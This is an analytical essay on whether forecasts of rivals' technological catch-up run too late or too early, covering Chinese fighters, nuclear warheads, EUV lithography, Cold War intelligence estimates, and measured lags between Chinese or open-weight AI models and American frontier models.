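In April 2009, while defending his decision to stop F-22 production at 187 aircraft, Defense Secretary Robert Gates reported intelligence that Russia would have an operational fifth-generation fighter in 2016 and China would have one in 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo*. He soon simplified the forecast. On 1 June he told airmen in Alaska that in 2020 the United States would have about 1,200 fifth-generation fighters and "the Chinese will have zero", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In Chicago on 16 July he said that China "is projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bad Bets*.

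China's J-20 first flew on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. The aircraft was a prototype, not ready for combat, but many people took the flight as proof that he had been wrong. On the way to Beijing, Gates had told reporters that he stood by his forecast of "a vast disparity" in deployed aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But in 2009 he had predicted no Chinese fighters at all in 2020, and now he was predicting only a large American lead in numbers.

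Forecasts of when the J-20 would be ready differed after the flight. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a US defense university study, still put the date at about 2020 because of difficulties with engines, electronics and fitting the systems together. The Pentagon thought the fighter might be operational by 2018, according to Defence IQ's *Chinese 'Fighternomics'*.

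China's defense ministry announced in September 2017 that the J-20 had entered service, and combat units began receiving it by February 2018. The forecast of 2020 was two to three years too late, and the Pentagon's 2018 date was almost exactly right. China had avoided the engine problem by using interim engines in the early aircraft while it developed a better one.

The 2009 intelligence was also wrong about Russia, but there the forecast date was too early. The Russian air force did not receive its first production Su-57 fighter until December 2020, more than four years after the forecast date if that meant early or mid-2016. Analysts had expected Russia to be ready before China, but China was first. A general tendency to underrate rivals cannot explain both errors. Analysts may have given too much weight to Russia's longer experience with advanced fighters.

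Gates also gave two forecasts for 2025. In June 2009 he said China would have "a few hundred" fifth-generation fighters by then, but in July he said only "a handful", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at a few hundred, so the June figure was about right. The July figure better suited his argument for buying fewer F-22s, because it made China look weaker. During the missile gap, the Air Force had the opposite interest because it wanted more weapons.

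His forecast for the United States was no better. By the end of 2020 the manufacturer had delivered just over 600 F-35s, the newer American stealth fighter, to American and foreign customers combined. Even counting every F-22 built for the Air Force, the United States could not have come close to 1,200. A commentator in the Washington Examiner's *ChiCom Surprise* had warned that only a fool would assume no further delays to the F-35.

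### Chinese nuclear warheads

China already had nuclear weapons, so the forecasts were about how many it would build. In 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the "low 200s" and projected that it would "at least double in size" over the next decade, which implied more than 400 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon revised its figures in later annual reports to Congress.

| Pentagon report | Warheads at the time | Projection |
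|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | Not given | At least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

By the Pentagon's own count, the doubling took about two years instead of ten. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2023 that growth was exceeding its earlier projections, according to Defense Daily's *China’s Nuclear Warhead Buildup Exceeding Previous Projections, New DoD Report Says*. The forecast of "at least double" was literally correct because it set a minimum, but few readers in 2020 would have taken it as a warning of 400 warheads in 2022.

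Some of the error may come from the starting figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent group, had already counted about 320 Chinese warheads at the start of 2020. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) gives SIPRI's latest figure as 620. By SIPRI's count, the arsenal nearly doubled in six years, still much faster growth than the Pentagon had projected.

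Nobody outside China knows how many nuclear warheads it has. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) could match the Pentagon's estimate only by assuming that many of China's new missile silos had warheads assigned to them.

The later projections could still prove too early. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported a "slower rate of production" but kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how slower production could amount to what the Pentagon called a "massive" expansion. The two are compatible, but the forecast requires faster growth. Starting from SIPRI's estimate of 620 warheads, China would need to add about 75 a year to reach 1,000 by the end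 of 2030. The Pentagon had counted about 100 new warheads a year between 2022 and 2024, before the slowdown. Its reports since 2023 have also omitted its projection for 2035.

The 2020 forecast probably misjudged China's aims more than its abilities. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on whom its leaders see as their main adversary. If so, a forecast based on decades of restraint would fail once the leaders began preparing for a different adversary. US analysts had made a similar mistake about Soviet ICBMs in the mid-1960s.

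### Machines for printing chips

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses a much shorter wavelength than older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it can print the finer features of the most advanced chips, including those used for AI.

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. In April 2021 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, warned that export controls would push China into making all its own chip technology within 15 years, or by about 2036. In December 2024 his successor, Christophe Fouquet, gave a similar figure for China's lag rather than for the time it would need, saying that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

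Both men had a commercial interest in the subject. China still provided about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters. Wennink's figure supported the argument that controls would backfire, and Fouquet's supported the argument that the existing ban was already working.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They had recruited engineers who had worked at Western companies to help them figure out how the technology worked. According to a summary in Asia Times, the team finished the machine in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

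In April 2025 Fouquet said that China would need many years to develop EUV technology. He was wrong if he meant a prototype, because China already had one or was about to, but he may well have been right if he meant a machine that a chip factory could rely on.

China was also still far from volume production in 2026. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* cited an analyst who put the country's EUV technology at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004. ASML's customers began selling chips made with EUV in quantity around 2019, 15 years later, so at the same pace Chinese chipmakers would do so in about 2041. In October a Shanghai company showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's commercial machines use at least 250 watts. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the system is three to five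 years from mass production.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history more systematically. It concludes that forecasters should start from the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines, then adjust for China's disadvantages and for its advantages, such as strong state support and the chance to learn from ASML's choices. The CIA's analysts made almost no allowance for Soviet advantages in 1948.

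| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Wennink | China makes all its own chip technology | By about 2036 |
| December 2025 | Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| December 2025 | People familiar with the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| June 2026 | Low and colleagues | Commercial-scale EUV machines | Late 2030s |
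| October 2026 | Li | Mass production of one company's light source | 2029 to 2031 |

None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to judge the forecasts. They conflict less than they seem to, because China could make a few working chips in 2030 and still need most of another decade to build EUV machines in quantity.

Immersion DUV machines, an older type that prints through a thin layer of water, provide an early test. Low and colleagues used the mid-2030s as their starting point for commercial-scale Chinese production. A month later, Reuters reported that China had begun producing such machines. This does not yet contradict the forecast of commercial-scale production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move toward limited commercial use, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares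 a Chinese target of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

### Copying, missing parts and mass production

Copying a proven computer design did not address the Soviets' main problems. In 1971 the CIA's analysts thought the logical design of Soviet computers was rather good. They attributed the problems to the factories, unreliable tape drives and printers, and poor service to users. Stolen designs had probably been more useful for nuclear weapons, because the Soviets needed relatively few devices and could spend almost any amount on them. China faces a manufacturing problem with EUV machines like the one Soviet computer makers had. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, many of which Chinese companies would have to replace.

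Export controls slowed Soviet computer production, but it is hard to say by how much. In 1985 CIA analysts attributed most of the lag to the Soviet system. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, managers had little reason to risk trying new technology, and secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work.

Even complete Western or Japanese factories did not always help the Soviets. A Japanese company built them a plant to make plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory, and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the company stopped making such memory itself. In its first 18 months, the plant ran at less than 5 percent of capacity, apparently because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

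China had more ways around missing parts for its fighters, since it could use less powerful engines and improve them later. Chipmakers can also partly do without EUV by printing a pattern in several steps with DUV machines, but this costs more and China still makes few DUV machines. China had no comparable need for foreign designs or parts for its warheads, yet the warhead forecast had the largest error of those that can already be scored. Because the pace depended mainly on a political decision, analysts could not work out a date from technical obstacles.

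A forecast's accuracy also depends on whether it is judged against the first example or a working industry. The J-20 took more than six and a half years to get from its first flight to service. Four years after the first Ryad prototypes, the Soviets were making at most a quarter of the number they had planned. In both cases, a forecaster who expected an industry to follow soon after a prototype would have predicted too early a date.

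Low production can also slow later progress. Major American chipmakers told CIA analysts or said publicly that high output had helped them improve quality by quickly exposing the steps that caused defects. The analysts suspected that the Soviets made only a hundredth to a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-Communist world, which gave them far fewer chances to learn. Chinese companies may have the same difficulty if they build five lithography machines for every 130 that ASML builds.

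## Whether the errors add up to a systematic bias

Selected examples can make forecasts look consistently too late or too early. A fairer test is to divide the predicted wait by the actual wait. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too late, and a ratio below 1 means it was too early. In July 1948, for example, the CIA expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 5.0 years, but it came in 1.2, a ratio of 4.3.

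### Scoring the main forecasts

The table includes one forecast from each series, so an estimate that the agencies repeated for years counts only once. Where analysts gave both an earliest and an expected date, the figures for the earliest date are in parentheses. A date given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, and a range counts as its midpoint. The forecasts for the Soviet bombers, the first ICBMs and the anti-missile system come from *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article written around 1969 by Abbot Smith, who helped produce the estimates.

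| Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted wait in years | Actual wait in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | First Soviet atomic bomb | 5.0 (2.0) | 1.2 | 4.3 (1.7) |
| 1950 | Soviet jet medium bombers | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| June 1953 | Soviet hydrogen bomb, if Joe-4 counts | 1.1 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| June 1953 | Soviet hydrogen bomb, if only a two-stage bomb counts | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| October 1954 | First Soviet ICBMs | 8.8 (5.8) | 5.8 | 1.5 (1.0) |
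| December 1955 | First Soviet satellite | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| December 1957 | 500 Soviet ICBMs | 3.5 (2.5) | At least 8 | At most 0.4 (0.3) |
| 1959 | Soviet anti-missile system | 5.5 (3.5) | 9 | 0.6 (0.4) |
| July 1963 | First Chinese atomic bomb | 1.8 (0.6) | 1.2 | 1.5 (0.5) |
| March 1967 | Soviet Moon landing | 3.8 (2.5) | Never happened | None |
| About 1969 | First Chinese ICBMs | 4 (3.4) | 12 | 0.3 (0.3) |
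| April 2009 | Chinese stealth fighter in service | 11.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| April 2009 | Russian stealth fighter in service | 7.2 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | Doubling of China's nuclear warheads | 10 | About 2 | 5 |

Only one of the two hydrogen bomb rows can be counted at a time, which leaves 12 forecasts with a ratio. Seven were too late and five too early if Joe-4 counts as a hydrogen bomb, and the split is six and six if only the two-stage bomb does.

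An ordinary average of the ratios of predicted to actual wait is misleading, because an early forecast's ratio must fall between 0 and 1 while a late one's can be 5 or 50. That average is 1.9 or 1.5, depending on how the hydrogen bomb is counted, which makes the forecasts look much too late. A geometric mean is fairer because it treats predicting twice the actual wait and predicting half of it as equal and opposite errors.

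| Date used | Geometric mean, counting Joe-4 | Geometric mean, counting the two-stage bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date, or the only date given | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Earliest date, where there is one | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The same 12 forecasts therefore come out between about 20 percent too late and 30 percent too early. The individual errors were large, averaging a factor of about two in one direction or the other. With so much scatter, 12 cases can't rule out a moderate bias. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, an average of 1.0 would be compatible with a true figure between about 0.6 and 1.7.

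The ratio also depends on which version of a forecast is used. For the Soviet atomic bomb, ORE's forecast of October 1946 gives a ratio of 1.8 instead of 4.3. For the Chinese bomb, the estimate of August 1964 gives about 6 instead of 1.5. Its date of mid-1965 was less than nine months off, but the ratio is high because the test was only seven weeks away when the estimate was made. The forecast for the Russian fighter missed by more than four years, yet its ratio of 0.6 is closer to 1.

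The apparent bias also depends on whose forecast one scores. For the Soviet atomic bomb, the prediction Groves made in November 1945 has a ratio between 4 and 5, while the one Senator Vandenberg made the following month has a ratio of 0.5. Truman's "never", which Houghton sets beside the other forecasts, has no finite ratio.

The opposite problem arises when the rival never matches the leader, so the forecast has no ratio. This is true of the Soviet Moon landing and of the German atomic bomb that Bethe and Teller feared in 1943. Leaving out such cases makes forecasts look later than they were, because it removes the most premature ones. One remedy is to use the minimum wait. The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991 without landing anyone on the Moon, so the actual wait was at least 24 years and the ratio at most about 0.15. Including this ratio lowers the two averages for expected dates,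 from 1.2 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 0.9.

### Studies of Soviet weapons

Several researchers have scored far more estimates than these, and they too disagree about the direction of the errors.

An April 1989 CIA review, which accompanies the chapter by Garthoff, comes closest to a test of catch-up dates. In it, the agency checked its forecasts for 17 Soviet long-range weapons that it had expected to enter service since 1970. The forecast dates were too early for ten weapons, accurate for six and too late for one. The reviewers said the early dates arose because analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, the Soviets had slowed some programs to stay within arms control limits, and other programs had run into serious technical trouble.

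Analysts also expected the Soviets to replace old weapons faster than they did. In 1975 they predicted that new models would make up more than 90 percent of the force's missiles and bombers by 1985, but the actual figure was less than 60 percent. The reviewers found the same error in every estimate from 1974 to 1986, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. This is strong evidence of a consistent bias, but on a narrow subject, since nearly all of these forecasts concerned new versions of weapons that the Soviets already had.

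Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, compared about 300 US estimates of Soviet bombers, ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles with figures that independent researchers compiled after the Cold War. The estimates were far too high under Eisenhower, too low under Lyndon Johnson, and mostly too high from the early Nixon years onward. Latham found that the more hawkish the president was, the more the agencies overstated Soviet forces, especially in forecasts of future years.

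Latham's explanation is that a president can't easily tell a good intelligence director from a mediocre one, and tends to think better of a director whose reports match what the president already believes. A director who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to shade estimates toward those beliefs. If this is right, the direction of the error depends on what the president believes, and there is no general tendency to expect rivals to catch up too late or too early.

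The 300 estimates are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests. Many are successive forecasts of the same forces, and they cover only seven presidents, one of whom, Eisenhower, is an outlier. Latham therefore treats them as seven independent observations. When Latham measured errors as percentages instead of numbers of weapons, one of the two measures of hawkishness no longer had a statistically significant effect. Latham also finds that the CIA vastly overestimated Soviet ICBM launchers for part of the 1970s, whereas the agency's reviewers concluded that its projections had accurately reflected the number of Soviet missiles and bombers throughout the decade.

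### Studies of nuclear programs

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, examined US intelligence assessments of 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb, including Germany in the 1940s and Iraq half a century later. Koch reported in *Weapons grade* (2010) that Montgomery found the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The abstract of *Misunderestimation*, an earlier version of the research, attributes the errors mainly to policy. Montgomery thought, for instance, that warnings about North Korea had become more alarming as American policy toward it hardened.

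Nine of 16 is only a little more than half, and the sample leaves out nine of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb. The research was also meant to explain intelligence failures, so its sample may include too many countries where the failures were well known.

Alex Bollfrass used American, British and German archives and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In an article for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that British and American estimates of nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Among errors since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress were ten times as common as overestimates. Analysts did worse on large programs and on those that imported much of their equipment, and better where international inspectors were present, even if the inspectors checked only declared sites.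 Bollfrass does not say how many estimates these percentages are based on. If more than 90 percent were right, the ten-to-one comparison covers fewer than a tenth of them.

The most transparent count is in Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which covers judgments from seven US estimates, issued between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries wanted or would acquire nuclear weapons. According to its online appendix, 199 judgments were clear enough to test, and another 54 were left out because they used words such as "could" or "might". A judgment counted as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not happen.

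By this rule 78 percent of the judgments were correct, but the record changed sharply around 1960.

| Period | Predicted, but did not happen | Happened, but not predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1958 | 18 | 4 | 21 of 43 |
| 1960 to 1966 | 8 | 13 | 135 of 156 |

In the late 1950s analysts expected far too many countries to seek the bomb. They would have done better by answering "no" every time, which would have been right in 25 of the 43 cases. In the 1960s analysts were right in 135 of 156 cases, which shows skill, since answering "no" every time would have been right in only 100. Their stated confidence had also become realistic. Events to which they gave a 75 percent chance happened 76 percent of the time, whereas in the late 1950s such events happened 35 percent of the time.

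Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and considers other explanations in the appendix. The most obvious is satellite photographs, since the first Corona satellites flew at about the same time, but the estimates improved most for Japan and the American allies in Europe, whose programs the satellites did not photograph. Of the countries they did photograph, only China and Israel had estimates from both before and after 1958, and accuracy rose for China but fell for Israel. Accuracy may therefore not depend mainly on evidence. For questions about intentions, analysts may have gained more from recognizing their past mistakes than from new photographs.

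### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What it counts | What makes an estimate right | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1989 | Weapons | Date of entry into service | Mostly too early |
| Latham | Forecasts of numbers | Size of the Soviet force | Varied with the president |
| Montgomery | Countries | Level of nuclear capability | Mostly overestimates of the rival |
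| Bollfrass | Estimates | State of the nuclear program | Mostly underestimates of the rival |
| Miller | Individual judgments | Whether a predicted event happened | Too many bombs predicted before 1960, then mixed |

Analysts can be right about a country's intentions and wrong about its abilities, or the reverse. In the 1950s they wrongly expected Sweden, Canada and several other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Miller counts these forecasts as errors, but they would not appear in a study of how quickly determined countries made progress. Bollfrass points out that analysts can estimate a country's ability from the technologies and materials it has, while even its own leaders may not know whether they will build a bomb.

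Counting by country gives each country equal weight, while counting by judgment gives most weight to the countries that analysts discussed most often. Miller's sample includes 20 judgments each on West Germany and Japan but only two on Pakistan. It has none on Libya, Iran or North Korea, three of the cases that Montgomery counts as overestimates.

A yes-or-no question is also much easier to get right than a date. Under Miller's usual ten-year window, the CIA's July 1948 forecast would count as correct, because the agency expected a Soviet bomb within ten years and one appeared. But the date it predicted was nearly four years too late. Some of the high success rates may therefore include forecasts with large timing errors.

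Two of the studies found errors of about ten to one, in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that they concern different kinds of milestone. A country developing its first nuclear weapon usually hides the work, so analysts miss part of it and think the country is further behind than it is. By the 1970s US analysts could watch the Soviets test new missiles, but they tended to assume that development would go smoothly, so their dates were too early when delays occurred. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both results.

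Researchers can disagree even about a single country. Montgomery counted North Korea as a case of overestimation, partly because the American claim that it was enriching uranium looked doubtful in 2010. That November, North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant. Bollfrass, writing in 2018, counted it as a case of underestimation. In the abstract of *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Montgomery and Sagan warn that it is ambiguous when nuclear programs begin and end, and that researchers seldom check whether other dates would change their findings. Miller did check, and found that using a different scholar's dates lowered the share of correct judgments only slightly, to 75 percent.

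### Why estimates resist scoring

Smith tried to calculate a success rate for all National Intelligence Estimates and gave up. The agencies had issued 1,200 to 1,500 of them since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgments. Most of these were probably right, but only because they were easy. Smith compared the resulting average to that of a major league baseball team playing amateurs. Scoring only the important judgments avoids this problem, but people disagree about which ones are important. Any success rate above 90 percent is open to the same objection that the judgments were easy, unless the researcher also shows how well a simple rule would have done.

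Many of the remaining judgments can't be checked, because some concern the effects of actions the United States never took and others concern facts that never became known. An estimate can also change the outcome if its warning leads the United States to act and prevent the predicted event.

Probability words also make errors harder to judge. Smith describes a convention in which "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, so an estimate was not necessarily bad if a probable event did not happen. Only a large set of such forecasts can show whether the percentage was right. Smith complained that officials instead called an estimate completely wrong if something "probable" did not happen.

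Smith's defense of the hydrogen bomb estimates shows how much the apparent bias depends on which estimates are selected. Smith cites a March 1953 estimate that it would be unsafe to assume the Soviets would not have a workable weapon by mid-1955, and another from 18 August, six days after the Soviets tested Joe-4, that a test might come at any time. Smith leaves out the June estimate, in which the agencies called a full-scale test very unlikely before mid-1954. A hostile critic would have quoted only the June estimate, and Smith admitted that friends and enemies of the agencies could each compile a long list in their own favor.

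Smith preferred to ask whether the agencies had given advance notice of important new Soviet weapons, and thought they always had in the previous 15 or 20 years. This is a reasonable test of warning but a weak one of timing. The forecasts for Soviet jet medium bombers and the Moscow anti-missile system both pass, although the bombers entered service two years after the forecast date and the anti-missile system arrived at least a year after the end of the predicted range.

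Bias also differs from overconfidence, and the evidence for overconfidence is stronger. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their judgments "overwhelmingly overconfident". Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, so events fall outside them on both sides. The analysts of December 1947 made this mistake when they were almost certain the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1951. Forecasters can be badly overconfident and still have errors that average out to zero.

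### Which errors people remember

Bollfrass argues that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose intelligence agencies' failures but not their ordinary competent work, and that scholars then judge the agencies by famous cases such as Pearl Harbor. Smith noticed the same pattern from inside the CIA. Senior officials often commented on particular estimates, and their most emphatic comments were almost always complaints.

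The 12 scored forecasts have this problem too. Historians have studied the Soviet atomic bomb and the missile gap closely because the errors were embarrassing. The forecast for the Chinese uranium plant at Lanzhou has received little attention, and its ratio is at least 12. Adding it would raise the lower average for expected dates from 1.0 to 1.2.

People probably remember forecasts that were too late better than those that were too early, because a rival's first test makes headlines on a particular day, while there is no such day for a test that never happens. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts on nuclear weapons remember the countries that acquired them unexpectedly and forget those that unexpectedly held back or gave them up. Forecasters had persistently expected more nuclear states, and sooner, than there turned out to be, so Pelopidas infers that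 there must have been far more pleasant surprises than unpleasant ones.

Experts can be slow to accept that a threat has not appeared. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that the Iraqis had moved them to Syria or buried them. Pelopidas blames this on the belief that nuclear weapons naturally spread. A simpler reason is that a search can prove a weapon exists but can hardly prove that it does not. A nuclear test therefore immediately shows that a forecast was too late, while a forecast that was too early can seem for years as if it might still come true.

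Some overestimates became famous because of what politicians did with them. The missile gap helped shape a presidential election, and the Iraq estimates helped start a war. Forecasts that proved too early but led to no major decision, such as those for the first Chinese ICBM, tend to be forgotten.

### What "systematically too late" would have to mean

A proper test of the claim would require deciding in advance which date to score, which event counts as a match, and which rivals to include. Rivals that later gave up should be among them. The claim would be true if rivals arrived before the most probable date clearly more often than after it. Including the Moon landing, seven of the 13 forecasts in the table were too late if Joe-4 counts, and six if it does not. Thirteen coin tosses give seven or more heads half the time. Luck would be an unlikely explanation only if about ten or more of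 the 13 forecasts were too late.

There is more support for the narrower claim that forecast dates tend to be too late when a rival gives a project the highest priority and hides it. This fits the Soviet atomic bomb, Joe-4, the Lanzhou plant and, to a lesser extent, the first Chinese bomb, as well as Bollfrass's finding about nuclear programs. But forecasters can use this pattern only if they know the rival's priorities beforehand, and analysts usually learned those afterward. In 1957 many analysts believed that the Soviets were giving ICBMs the highest priority, so a rule of moving forecast dates earlier for such projects would have made the missile gap forecasts even worse.

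## How far AI followers lag and how earlier forecasts of that lag have fared

AI developers hide much less than the Soviet atomic project did. They sell access to their models or publish them, so outsiders can run the same test on the leader's and follower's models and measure the lag. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model on one broad index was about three months behind the leader. Other tests of Chinese models from 2026 have given lags of two to eight months.

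### The measured lag

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a proprietary model stays under its developer's control. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest proprietary ones are American, so many people use the lag between open-weight and proprietary models as a proxy for the lag between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and proprietary models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo's longer lag is a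 poor measure of American ability, because the leading American companies keep their best models proprietary.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity than overall. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

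In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity alone, it matched an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in that field, according to the Anthropic article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

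### How test scores become months

Each of these figures is a present lag, the time since the leader first reached the score that the follower has now.

Raschka's method is the simplest. It counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model became available for download. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Measuring the lag on release day therefore always gives the lowest figure. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

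CAISI combines many tests with a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model *i* has a capability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates models' capabilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and every 200 points of capability multiply its odds by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. To convert this gap into months, CAISI looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek's level and found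 that GPT-5 had done so about eight months earlier.

The conversion from points to months depends on how fast the leader was improving. In the first five months of 2026 the average gap on Epoch's index was eight points, or four months, which implies that the leaders had been gaining about two points a month. If they had been gaining four, the same eight-point gap would have been a lag of only two months. For the same reason, these figures are not directly comparable with the gap of "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which could be a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on the test.

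### Why the results differ

Evaluators can disagree widely about a single model. The table adds results from yaroslavvb's online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, and from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Model | yaroslavvb, general | CAISI, general | AISI, cybersecurity |
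|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | About 8 months | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | About 6 months | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of benchmark, or standard test, probably explains most of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI got eight months by including private tests, and it chose its tests before seeing the results. The online post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. But outsiders can't check private tests.

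Estimates of the lag disagree even for older models. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which implies that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and gave Llama 86 points and GPT-4o 95.5. By its account, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December.

A follower can also be close in one subject and far behind in another. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17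 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never took full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

A developer may be more capable in cybersecurity than its model's scores suggest. Moonshot, for example, deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

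Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the lag between public models. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security defenders. CAISI, which had access, found that it scored 57 percent on a test of exploit writing, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. A comparison limited to public models would have left out the leader. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they seem to have less reason to hold them back.

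Models usually do better on a test when they have the computing power to work for longer. CAISI gives every model the same budget for each task, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out how much work each country could do in total. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A country that could run seven times as many copies of an equally good model would still have a large lead.

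### If the lag had stayed the same

People who talk about the AI race mostly say how far behind China is now and seldom predict when it will catch up. An estimate of the current lag implies a catch-up date only if the lag stays the same. For example, someone who heard in April 2026 that China was eight months behind might have expected it to match that month's best American models in December.

Each evaluator's later figures show how well this assumption would have worked.

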